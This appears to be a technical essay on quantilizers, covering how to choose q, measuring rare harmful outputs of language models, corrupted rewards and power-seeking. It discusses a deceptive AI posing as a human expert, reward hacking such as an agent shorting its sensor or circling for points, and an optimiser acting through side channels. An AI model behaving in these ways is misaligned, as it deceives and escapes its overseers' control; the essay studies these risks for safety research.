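Designers can also ask for more than ordinary human performance. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers a language model trained on human writing. The designers tell it in a prompt that the author is a good person who wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how. The model's possible continuations form the base distribution. To get better plans, the designers can add that the author is extremely capable.

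Even with the plain version of the prompt, the model may continue in the voice of someone who wrongly believes they are good, since such a person could have written the same opening. With the version that asks for great ability, the model may also write as a capable biologist whose invention has a terrible side effect, such as making engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn regards this as a general problem with giving people more capability, not one specific to AI.

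The more serious case is a deceptive AI that poses as a good and brilliant human expert. As the designers demand better and better plans, it becomes less likely that a real expert wrote them. At some point, a superhuman AI posing as an expert may become the more likely author. Because the model predicts what text would come next, it would then write what such an AI would write.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that, according to the model, one author in 1,000 is a real expert and one in a billion is an AI posing as an expert. Suppose also that the AI has a 50% chance of meeting any standard the designers set.

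- If a real expert reaches the standard one time in 1,000, the expert accounts for one text in a million and the AI for one in two billion. The AI wrote about 0.05 per cent of the texts that qualify.
- If an expert reaches it one time in a million, the AI wrote a third of them.
- If an expert reaches it one time in ten million, the AI wrote 83 per cent.

In this example, the AI never became more common, but experts dropped out as the standard rose. The calculation is the same whether the designers set the standard in the prompt or the quantilizer sets it by keeping only the highest scores, but the 1/q bound covers only the quantilizer's filtering. If the prompt has already raised ε to one in three, a large q gives no protection.

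The weakest part of the calculation is the starting figure of one in a billion, which nobody knows how to estimate. It depends on how often deceptive AIs appear in the training text, including in fiction, and on what the model has learned about how a deceptive AI would write. A model trained on human writing may also be unable to imitate a superhuman AI well enough for the plan to work. In that case, the plan would be dangerous only if its flaws didn't lower its score.

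A commenter on Jermyn's essay suggested approaching high ability gradually. The designers would ask the model only for the work of a fairly good biologist, then add its outputs to its training data, so that the standard of work it produced for that request improved over time. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden switch from human-like authors to AI-like ones, but didn't find it very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous misaligned model. In practice, the operators would also need some way to tell where on that path the model was.

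Jermyn argues more broadly that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. Another commenter replied that the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering is probably not very important, and that the bigger danger is a training distribution that was never safe. On this view, quantilizers are for cases where the distribution is actually safe and the task doesn't need much filtering.

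The formula ε/q partly supports this. Operators might reasonably choose q anywhere between 0.1 and 0.001, a hundredfold range, but their uncertainty about ε could easily be a millionfold. If ε is one in a trillion, every q in that range is very safe. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of disaster could be as high as one in a hundred at q = 0.1, and disaster could be certain at q = 0.001. The commenter is right that ε deserves most of the attention, but the filtering still matters because it determines how small ε has to be.

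### Can operators measure ε?

Operators can sample from a learned base distribution as often as they like, which they can't do with people. The quantilizer's risk depends on the extreme strategies in the distribution it actually draws from, so if operators could measure the total probability of those strategies in γ̂, they would avoid the problem of model error and wouldn't need to know τ.

The simplest method is to draw many outputs and count the disasters. If n draws contain none, the operators can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that ε is below one in a million would therefore take about three million clean draws. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the count is almost always zero when the probability is much smaller than 1/n, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. At q = 10⁻⁶,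 those two probabilities would give risks of one in 10,000 and one in 100 trillion.

A small number of draws from a current language model can miss harmful answers that it sometimes gives. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to be safe, without using tricks to get round the training. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. The figure rose from 1 to 27.1 per cent for Phi-4, and from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B.

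Angell and colleagues avoid drawing so many answers by using importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, then draw answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and give harmless answers a weight of zero. The average weight across all the answers estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer.

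Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version does so half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000. Adding their weights and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would have only a 5 per cent chance of including a harmful one.

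The estimate varies less when the unsafe version stays fairly close to the original. The researchers therefore blend the two models, or switch back to the original after the first part of the answer, and search for the combination that works best. Their estimates match those from direct sampling but use 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

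This is a real saving, but it doesn't show that the method works for much rarer events. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request and left out every request for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The smallest non-zero estimate among their published examples is 5 × 10⁻¹², for Phi-4. At that rate, direct sampling would produce about one harmful answer in 200 billion, so no one has confirmed the figure. An estimate like this can be much too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the kinds of harmful answer that the original model gives. For a quantilizer, the unsafe version would have to produce the same kinds of extreme strategy as the original model, including ones the operators haven't thought of.

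The same work suggests that small changes to a task can greatly change ε. The researchers had another language model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.0002 for one request and 0.45 for its most harmful rewording. If plans behave like these answers, an ε measured for one description of a task may be wrong by a factor of thousands for another description of the same task.

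Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this variation by using a small set of requests to forecast the worst request in a much larger set. They estimate the probability that each request in the small set produces the harmful behaviour, take the ten highest values, and fit a line relating a transformed version of the probability to the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to make forecasts for larger sets. They tested this on sets up to a thousand times larger. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

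Operators who used such forecasts for ε would need a wide safety margin. The method's forecasts for the worst request were also too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. That assumption would break if the quantilizer took on new kinds of task or if its prompt were changed to ask for more ability.

Other researchers have estimated much smaller probabilities by studying much simpler events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often a random input makes a small model of one, two or four layers choose one particular token (a word or fragment of a word) as its next output. They can check their estimates because they know the true probabilities, which lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

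The new method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine steps that each happen one time in ten given the one before, and each step's probability is easy to estimate. The method works on the model's internal activity rather than text, and its accuracy is limited by its approximate description of what that activity normally looks like.

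Some older methods searched for inputs that would produce the token, often found none, and returned an estimate of zero. Another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice between methods should depend on which mistake is worse. For a quantilizer, an estimate of zero is the worst mistake, because it would appear to justify any q.

The table compares these results with what a quantilizer might need. The last row assumes that operators use q = 0.001 and accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per action, so ε has to be at most 0.001 × 0.000001.

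| Work | Event | Range the researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to a given request | Down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Jones and colleagues | The worst request in a large set | Up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test |
| Parulekar and Liu | One particular token from a small model | Down to 1 in a billion |
| Needed for the quantilizer | A disastrous plan that scores very high | Down to 1 in a billion |

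For whole answers from a working language model, the gap is about a factor of 100,000. Operators could narrow it by using a larger q or accepting more risk. At q = 0.1, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, ε need only be below one in 10,000, which is about the lowest rate researchers can check now. Operators could also save effort by judging only the top-scoring fraction q of plans, since a quantilizer never uses the others. To show that ε is below one in a billion at q = 0.001, they would still have to generate about three billion plans but judge only three million.

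Better sampling doesn't make the judge more accurate. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that escape detection. False alarms also limit what can be measured. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless plan in 10,000, the share of plans it flags will never fall much below one in 10,000, however safe the model is. People could recheck the flagged plans, but that wouldn't find the harmful plans the judge missed.

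Extreme strategies are likely to be much harder to judge than answers to harmful requests. A reader can usually tell whether an answer explains how to forge a passport, but a disastrous trading plan may look excellent until someone carries it out. If the operators had a judge that could recognize disastrous plans, they could use it to check the one plan the quantilizer picked, which would take far less work than judging three million plans to measure ε. The remaining risk would then come from the extreme strategies that the judge misses, and the operators would estimate the probability of those as zero if they used the same judge to count them.

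## How small q must be for usefulness and how large for safety

Whether any q is both safe and useful depends on how common good strategies and extreme ones are in the base distribution. Let s be the total base probability of strategies that do the task well and safely, and let δ be the highest probability of disaster the operators will accept from one action. As before, ε is the total base probability of extreme strategies.

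Suppose extreme strategies have the highest proxy utility, useful ones come next, and the many strategies below them are harmless but don't do the task. This order is bad for the operators but likely, because extreme strategies score very high by definition.

### The two limits

The chance of disaster is ε/q as long as q is at least ε. To keep it at or below δ, operators need q ≥ ε/δ.

The useful and extreme strategies together have a base probability of s + ε. If q is larger than that, the agent fills the rest of its slice with strategies that don't do the task, and its chance of success is s/q. For the agent to succeed on nearly every draw, q must therefore be no larger than about s + ε.

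Some value of q meets both conditions only if ε/δ ≤ s + ε. Rearranging gives ε ≤ δs/(1 − δ), or roughly ε ≤ δs when δ is small. The table shows how rare extreme strategies have to be.

| Useful strategies (s) | Largest ε if δ is 1 in 100 | Largest ε if δ is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

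In the last row, δ is one in 10,000. If ε is exactly one in 10 billion, q has to be almost exactly one in a million. If ε is one in a trillion, q can be anywhere between one in 100 million and one in a million. If ε is one in a billion, safety requires a q of at least one in 100,000, and at that setting the agent does its task only one time in ten.

Operators rarely know s, but they can estimate it roughly from the difficulty of the task. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) suggests thinking of a 0.001-quantilizer as about as intelligent as the best one in 1,000 humans, though it warns against trusting this comparison very far. By that comparison, a task that only one person in a million could do has an s of about one in a million. The quantilizer can then do it safely only if disastrous strategies are thousands of times rarer than one in a million.

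The ten trading plans fail this test. If the mispriced bond and the merger forecast count as successes, s is 9 per cent, while ε is 1 per cent for the market crash. Reliable success needs a q of at most 0.1, and at q = 0.1 the crash has a 10 per cent chance. Operators who will accept only a 1 per cent chance of a crash must use q = 1, which is plain imitation, and they then get one of the two good plans only 9 per cent of the time.

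### Why drawing again doesn't help

A larger, safer q might still seem worthwhile if most failures are harmless. The agent would usually achieve nothing, but the operators could let it draw again until it succeeds.

But the agent then needs more draws, which restore exactly the risk that the larger q removed. For any q above s + ε, one draw succeeds with probability s/q and causes a disaster with probability ε/q, so the ratio of disasters to successes is ε/s whatever q is. An agent that keeps drawing until it succeeds or causes a disaster will cause a disaster with probability ε/(s + ε), the same as a single draw at q = s + ε.

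When q is below s + ε, the slice still contains every extreme strategy but loses some useful ones, so the ratio of extreme to useful strategies rises to ε/(q − ε). The table assumes that s is one in a million and ε is one in 100 million.

| q | Chance of success | Chance of disaster | Disasters per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
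| 0.00000101 (s + ε) | 99% | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0000001 | 90% | 10% | 1 in 9 |
| 0.00000002 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 1 |
| 0.00000001 (ε) | 0 | 100% | No successes |

Operators can limit the total risk by limiting the number of draws, but then the task may never get done. When the proxy ranks extreme strategies above useful ones, no choice of q brings the ratio of extreme to useful draws below ε/s, because the quantilizer multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. To lower the ratio further, operators have to change the base distribution or the proxy. If the proxy ranked the useful strategies above the extreme ones, any q up to s would avoid disaster. The ratio would be ε/s at every q if the proxy mixed the two groups evenly.

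### Too large, too small, and no right value

In an early forum discussion of how quantilizers fail, each action is a point on a graph of proxy utility against hidden cost. Most actions have mediocre proxy utility and low cost. A thinner tail of actions has higher proxy utility and also low cost, and a much thinner tail beyond it has even higher proxy utility but very high cost. Quantilization can work here if the top q fraction of actions includes much of the first tail, so that the second tail makes up only a small part of that fraction.

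A quantilizer does little better than the people it imitates if q is too large, because mediocre actions then fill most of the slice. This happens at q = 0.01 in the last table. If q is too small, the slice contains only the harmful tail, as it does at q = ε.

In another case, only harmful actions get a high score. Then s is close to zero, and no q works. Lowering q replaces mediocre actions with harmful ones, so the designers need a different proxy.

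An alternative from the same discussion is for the agent to pick from all actions that score within some percentage of the best one. This makes mediocre results less likely but a slice full of harmful actions more likely. Among the trading plans, a rule that accepts any plan scoring at least half as much as the best keeps three plans, as q = 0.1 does. If the crash made 1,000 points instead of 100, the same rule would keep only the crash. The quantilizer's slice would stay the same, because a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores.

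A score-based cut makes more sense if the designers cap the proxy. Suppose an agent has to make one paperclip, and extra paperclips earn nothing. The designers could leave steel, simple machinery and a pair of robot arms within its reach. They would then know that at least one safe plan scores close to the maximum, and there are probably many similar plans.

This arrangement raises s, which helps as much as lowering ε by the same factor. If s rises from one in a million to one in 100, operators can tolerate extreme strategies that are 10,000 times more common. But operators can be confident that a safe plan exists only if they can roughly see how to do the task themselves, which is much harder for tasks they need an AI to do than for making a paperclip.

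### The best q when k is known

In the limits so far, every strategy is a success, a disaster or a harmless failure. Operators who care about degrees of success can instead choose the q that maximizes Taylor's guarantee, which is the slice's average score minus k/q. Here k is the expected hidden harm of one draw from the base distribution.

The guarantee is the total score in the slice, weighted by base probability, minus k, all divided by q. Because k stays the same whatever the size of the slice, adding another action raises the guarantee only if the action's score is higher than the current guarantee. So the operators should extend the slice down the ranking until the next action scores no more than the current guarantee.

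In the trading example with k = 10, the five best plans have a guarantee of 10.9 points. The index fund and the large firms score 20 each, which is above that guarantee, so including them in the slice raises it to 15.3. Corporate bonds score 10, which is below the new guarantee, so the slice should stop before them, at q = 0.62. With k = 1, the same rule gives q = 0.1.

When scores vary continuously, the best q is the one at which the lowest score in the slice equals the guarantee. If base scores are uniform between 0 and 1, scores in the top fraction q run from 1 − q to 1 and average 1 − q/2. The guarantee is then 1 − q/2 − k/q, which equals the lowest score, 1 − q, when q = √(2k).

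Scores may instead have an exponential tail of scale a, so the chance of scoring above x is e^(−x/a). There is then no highest score, and the average score above any cut-off is the cut-off plus a. The guarantee equals the cut-off when k/q = a, so the best q is k/a, provided k is below a.

Some proxies could have heavier tails than this. The last row of the table uses a proxy whose scores start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x².

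| Base scores | Best q | Guaranteed value | Highest expected hidden cost at the best q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1, k below 0.5 | √(2k) | 1 − √(2k) | √(k/2) |
| Exponential tail, k below a | k/a | a × ln(a/k) | a |
| Heavier tail, k below 1 | k² | 1/k | 1/k |

Suppose k is 0.0002. With uniform scores, the best q is 0.02, and the quantilizer scores 0.99 on average with an expected hidden cost of at most 0.01, for a guarantee of 0.98, compared with about 0.5 for imitation. If the scores instead have an exponential tail of scale 1, the best q is 0.0002. The average score is 9.5 and the expected hidden cost is at most 1, for a guarantee of 8.5, compared with about 1 for imitation.

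The last column of the table shows that a safer base distribution doesn't always make the best quantilizer safer. It does with uniform scores. With an exponential tail, a lower k also lowers the q given by the formula, which brings the permitted hidden cost back to a. With the heavier tail, a safer base distribution leads to *more* permitted harm, because the possible gains from selection grow even faster than the risk.

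This matters most if the hidden cost comes from rare disasters. Suppose each disaster adds 1,000 points of hidden cost and the tail is exponential with scale 1. Then ε is k/1,000, and the chance of disaster at the best q is up to one in 1,000, whether k is 0.1 or 0.0001. Operators who want a lower risk also have to apply the limit q ≥ ε/δ and accept a lower guarantee.

### What happens if the estimate of k is wrong

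In the next table, the true k is 0.0002, and the exponential tail has a scale of 1. The operators choose the q that would be best if their estimate were right.

| Estimate of k | q for uniform scores | Guaranteed value | q for an exponential tail | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 8.5 |
| 100 times too high | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 4.9 |
| 100 times too low | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.000002 | −86 |

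With uniform scores, misestimating k in either direction does modest damage, because q depends on the square root of k and the score can't exceed 1. With an exponential tail, an estimate that is too high reduces the guarantee by less than half, but one that is too low can make it heavily negative. In this example, the guarantee reaches zero when the estimate is about 12 times too low. Operators who don't know the shape of the tail should therefore prefer to overestimate k.

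Hidden benefits also raise the best q. If they can be as large as c points, Carey's version of the guarantee leads to the same formulas with k + c in place of k. With uniform scores and k = 0.0002, allowing for hidden benefits of up to 0.02 raises the best q from 0.02 to about 0.2.

### When imitation is best

The best q may be 1, which means imitating the base distribution. Carey's informal condition is that quantilization is best if some fairly common actions do much better than average, and that operators should otherwise imitate. The clearest case for imitation is a proxy that gives every action the same score, because selecting among those actions gains nothing and any departure from the base distribution can add hidden harm.

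If we still assume there are no hidden benefits, the fee argument shows that imitation (q = 1) is best only when the lowest-scoring action scores at least as much as imitation guarantees. This requires k to be at least the average base score minus the lowest score, which is 21.9 points for the trading plans. When k is 20, the best choice is therefore q = 0.92, which discards only the plan to hold cash and raises the guarantee from 1.9 to 2.1.

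As this example suggests, some trimming is nearly always best in theory, but the gain can be too small to matter. Carey thought imitation would be the right choice for many reward functions, and in practice that is a fair judgement if k is at all uncertain.

Carey also considered what happens as q falls to zero. If k is above zero, the penalty grows without limit, and the agent's average score could grow as fast only if the base distribution's average score were infinite. A pure maximiser can therefore have the best guarantee only in that very unusual case. If k is zero, no action in the base distribution causes any hidden harm, and the agent can safely take its best-scoring action.

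### Counting corrupt states instead of costs

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and his co-authors derive a cut-off from a different kind of knowledge. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, or situations, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In some states, called corrupt, the reward it observes differs from the true one. For example, a cleaning robot could stand in the shower, short-circuit its sensor and observe the maximum reward. The designers know an upper limit on the number of corrupt states, but not which states they are.

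The agent first wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold, goes there and stays. (The paper uses q for the number of corrupt states and δ for the threshold. Here x is the share of states that are corrupt and t is the threshold.)

The main result needs three more assumptions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state. Good states are also common enough that, for any x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of the states have a true reward below x. For instance, at least half the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more.

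The cut-off then follows from a short calculation.

1. At least a share 1 − t of the states reach the threshold.
2. In the worst case, every corrupt state is among them and has a true reward of 0. The agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most x/(1 − t).
3. Otherwise it gets a true reward of at least t. Its guaranteed average reward is therefore t × (1 − x/(1 − t)).
4. This is highest when (1 − t)² = x, which gives t = 1 − √x and a guarantee of (1 − √x)².

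If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and the guaranteed reward is about 0.94. An agent that knew the true rewards could get at most 1, so the loss is about 0.06. Everitt and his co-authors prove that, under similar assumptions, an ordinary reward-maximising agent can lose nearly everything, as can an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one.

In quantilizer terms, this agent keeps the top √x of the states. Taylor's guarantee would give √(2x) if scores were uniform, since each corrupt state can hide a loss of 1, which makes k equal to x. The two rules differ because the calculation above counts each good state at only the threshold reward, whereas Taylor's uses the average score of the slice. Under both rules, the share to keep should grow with the square root of x, as long as rewards have a ceiling.

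### Why the square-root rule doesn't cover catastrophe

In this model, a corrupt state's true reward can be as low as 0 but no lower, so the worst outcome for the agent is no worse than standing idle. With one corrupt state in 1,000, the rule allows up to a 3.2 per cent chance that the agent chooses a corrupt state and stays there for good. That risk is reasonable if the corrupt state is a robot stuck in a shower, but not if it is a market crash.

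If we extend the calculation so that a corrupt state does L points of harm instead of earning nothing, the best share to keep rises from √x to √((1 + L)x). With x still at one in 1,000 and L at 99, the agent should keep the top 32 per cent of states, and its guarantee falls from 0.94 to 0.37. With L at 999, it should keep every state, so it shouldn't select at all.

The assumption of no traps is a more basic obstacle. The agent visits every state, including the corrupt ones, before it chooses. If one of them were an irreversible disaster, the agent would cause it while exploring, before the threshold had any effect. Everitt and his co-authors also acknowledge that agents outside toy problems usually can't stay in a state at will.

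The result is weaker for agents that have to keep moving. Such an agent chooses among policies, or ways of behaving, that each earn their reward from a separate set of states. The threshold applies to a policy's average reward from its set, so an agent that spends nine tenths of its time travelling between rewarding states can't use a threshold above 0.1, and its guarantee is then also below 0.1.

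The reason for using separate sets applies to quantilizers in general. Suppose 99 buttons lead to a corrupt room and one leads to a room with a slightly lower but genuine reward. An agent that picks a button at random ends up in the corrupt room 99 per cent of the time, while one that picks a room at random does so half the time. The rooms are the same, but ε/s is 99 in the first case and 1 in the second. A base distribution over plans can have the same fault if there are many ways to carry out one harmful idea and few ways to do the job properly.

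Everitt and his co-authors tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was actually worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the rest were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The second column gives the expected reward if the agent is equally likely to choose the corrupt tile or any of the goal tiles. The last column is for Q-learning, a standard method that maximises observed reward.

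| Goal tiles | Even choice | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent did about as well as expected from choosing evenly among the selected tiles, and far better than Q-learning. With one goal tile it did worse, especially at t = 0.8, the threshold given by the square-root rule for one corrupt tile in 25. All three thresholds should select the same tiles, so the trained agent can't have been choosing evenly among them, as its definition requires.

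The rule's guarantee at that threshold would be 0.64, but it doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles are worth only 0.1 and good states aren't plentiful. The results do fit the paper's broader conclusion that success depends on the number of good solutions per corrupt one, which is the inverse of the ratio ε/s.

The paper's most hopeful example is a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. A quantilizing agent that gave up about that much of its score could probably choose from a wide range of winning strategies. The range of q values that are both useful and safe is much wider when the proxy overrates extreme strategies only slightly than when it ranks them far above everything else.

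### Deriving q instead of setting it by hand

A popular introduction, *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, describes q as something operators adjust to suit their tolerance for risk. Operators still have to work out how much risk a given q carries. Several proposals try to derive q from something easier to specify or measure.

Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, derives q from a performance threshold β. The designers choose β, and the agent draws from the base distribution on the condition that the total reward is at least β. q is then the share of the base distribution that reaches β. In practice, Kolb suggests approximating this by capping the reward at β, so that the agent gains nothing from exceeding it.

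If β marks the point where strategies start to do the task well, this share is s + ε. That is a good value for q because it is the smallest at which the ratio of disasters to successes is still ε/s. The designers can reach it without knowing s or ε, but they need to know ε to tell whether the resulting risk is acceptable. A demanding β can also produce a tiny q that nobody chose. It would be sensible to estimate the share before running the agent, and to lower β if the share is below ε/δ.

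Gillen starts from the reliability of the proxy. He objects to deriving q from a limit on hidden cost, because designers don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. They can, however, measure how well the proxy predicts true value on ordinary behaviour. They compare its predictions with people's judgements of the outcomes, using examples they didn't train it on, and calculate an upper limit on its average error, known in machine learning as a generalization bound.

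The quantilizer can multiply this average error by at most 1/q. Gillen's agent considers every utility function consistent with that limit and chooses the distribution over actions with the best worst-case value. As the proxy improves, the agent automatically optimises harder. Unlike the error in Taylor's Goodhart version, Gillen's measure of error also reflects how uncertain the agent is about each action, so the best distribution sometimes also leaves out the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too noisy.

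This measurement is better than a guess, but the bounds can be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16 per cent on the error of a program that recognises handwritten digits, when its estimated true error was 1.8 per cent. An overestimate of this size would make q three times too large with uniform scores and nine times too large with an exponential tail. The larger q is safer but reduces performance, and Gillen expects that this will tempt people to bypass the limit.

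Rare disasters are a harder problem. Gillen's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so a catastrophe has to fit on the same scale as ordinary outcomes. Suppose the designers check 10,000 ordinary actions and find no error. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the average error is below about 0.0003. If ordinary scores are uniform from 0 to 1, this allows a q of about 0.024, which is quite strong selection. But if 0 stands for a catastrophe and ordinary outcomes all lie between 0.999 and 1, the same evidence allows only q = 0.77. To justify q = 0.024 on that scale, the designers would need about ten million checks without an error.

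An earlier AI Safety Camp team raised a more general doubt in *AISC team report: soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023). The team asked what an agent would have to be ignorant of for maximising expected utility to be a mistake. They concluded that an agent with ideal beliefs about how its proxy can go wrong should maximise expected utility, because those beliefs would already discount any score that looks too good.

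In one example, each action's error came from a normal distribution, but the errors varied much more for some actions than for others. A very high score was therefore more likely to come from a large error than from a valuable action. Actions with moderate scores had the highest expected true value, so any small q would have been a poor choice because it limits the draw to the top-ranked actions.

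Real agents don't have ideal beliefs. If an agent's beliefs are slightly wrong, it is maximising a new proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to that proxy instead. The team thought adding further layers of beliefs about beliefs was unlikely to help. A q derived from a formula has the same weakness, because it is only as reliable as the designers' figure for k, their error bound or their assumption about the tail.

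## Whether a quantilizer with very small q still differs from a maximiser

A quantilizer becomes a maximiser only as q approaches zero, so even at q = one in a billion it is formally a different kind of agent. One way to judge the difference is to count the bits of selection a quantilizer applies, which is log₂(1/q). This is about 10 bits at q = 0.001 and about 30 at one in a billion, and each halving of q adds one more.

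The wiki entry *Quantilization* lists a November 2021 post by the LessWrong user itaibn0, which claims that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well at any goal as a perfect maximiser that can output only n bits. According to itaibn0, people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with the idea. If using a quantilizer is equivalent to restricting an AI in this way, it fails too.

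### The argument for equivalence

The proof shows that each agent can do about as well as the other, meaning that it can match the other if given a fixed number of extra bits, b, which doesn't grow with n.

**The quantilizer matches the limited maximiser.** Suppose the base distribution chooses a strategy by writing a random program, with a coin flip for each bit. A given n-bit program then has probability about 2⁻ⁿ, or at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵇ⁾ after allowing for details of the encoding. Let a be the best strategy that the maximiser can describe in n bits. If q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵇ⁾, the quantilizer's slice is no larger than the base probability of a, so every strategy in the slice scores at least as high as a.

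**The limited maximiser matches the quantilizer.** A pseudo-random number generator is a short program whose output looks random but is the same every time. It can produce a fixed list of strategies that resembles random draws from the base distribution. About one entry in 2ⁿ will be in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so the chance that a list of 8 × 2ⁿ entries contains none of these is about one in 3,000. The maximiser outputs the position of a good entry, which takes n + 3 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the instruction to carry out that entry. This gets it into the quantilizer's slice, though matching the slice's average score may take another bit or two.

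The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that strategies have a rich encoding, so that a short program can stand for a long and complicated plan. The environment can provide such an encoding if the agent can walk to a computer, type in a program and connect whatever equipment the program needs. The second is that the base distribution favours short programs, giving each n-bit strategy a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. itaibn0 suggested that random behaviour might have this property by itself. For example, a random strategy might type a program into another computer and then switch the agent off, so that none of the strategy's remaining bits matter.

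When n is large, adding a few bits to the fixed allowance b hardly affects performance, but each extra bit doubles the limit on how much likelier a harmful action can become. If b is 20, two agents that count as equivalent can have risk limits that differ by a factor of about a million. This allowance would also make the first half of the proof empty at q = 0.001, because the quantilizer has only about 10 bits of selection, and subtracting 20 leaves none to compare with a maximiser's. So the result is mainly about quantilizers with extremely small q.

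### What changes when people supply the base distribution

One reply to the post was that a quantilizer is only as safe or as smart as its base distribution. Almost all random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer that drew from them would need an extremely small q to make coffee. But suppose people steering the robot with a joystick make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that draws from a model imitating them should then do better than they do.

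The commenter accepted that this is technically equivalent to an imitator of humans plus a superintelligence that outputs only two bits. But those two bits are the imitator's random seed, so they can only select among things a person might do with the joystick and can't describe a new plan.

Equal performance therefore doesn't imply equal risk. An agent that uses 30 bits to pick one of a billion draws from human behaviour might get the same score as one that sends 30 bits of its own choosing straight to a machine. But the first agent can make a disaster at most about a billion times likelier than it is among people, while the second can do something no person would ever do.

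The commenter also noted that the two designs might work differently inside. A powerful optimiser that calculates the best seed might affect the world through its own hardware, for instance by disturbing the computer's memory, even if its official output is only two bits. The 1/q bound covers only the action the agent selects, not the side effects of selecting it.

So itaibn0's conclusion seems too strong for a quantilizer that imitates people, but a human base distribution doesn't make every small q safe. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to write out a plan. A maximiser chooses all of them, while a quantilizer at q = one in a billion chooses the equivalent of about 30 and leaves the rest to random sampling from the base distribution. By that measure it is far from a maximiser. But if extreme strategies score highest and have a total base probability of one in a billion, those 30 bits are enough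 to select one every time.

Safety depends on how the number of bits compares with log₂(1/ε), not on the length of the plan. For example, let s be one in 1,000, ε one in a billion and δ one in 10,000. The agent needs about 10 bits of selection to do its task reliably, and 30 bits would make disaster certain. To keep the chance of disaster within δ, the operators have to stay about 13 bits below 30, so they can use between about 10 and 17 bits.

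However small q is, a quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under its base distribution. But a language model used as the base distribution normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so as q approaches zero the quantilizer approaches a maximiser over all possible texts.

### Do quantilizers seek power?

Other research suggests a different reason why q may make little difference. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli study which decision rules tend to seek power, meaning that they keep many possible outcomes within reach. Turner and other colleagues had already proved that agents that maximise reward tend to do this. The new theorem extends this result to many other rules, including quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which gives every option the same probability.

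Their simplest example uses Pac-Man, who can go one way and die at once, or go the other way and get either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a maximiser chooses fruit in four of the six possible orders. The table shows what a quantilizer does at q = 0.5, when each outcome has a base probability of one third.

| Rank of death | Number of orders | Chance of death | Chance of fruit |
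|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 1 |

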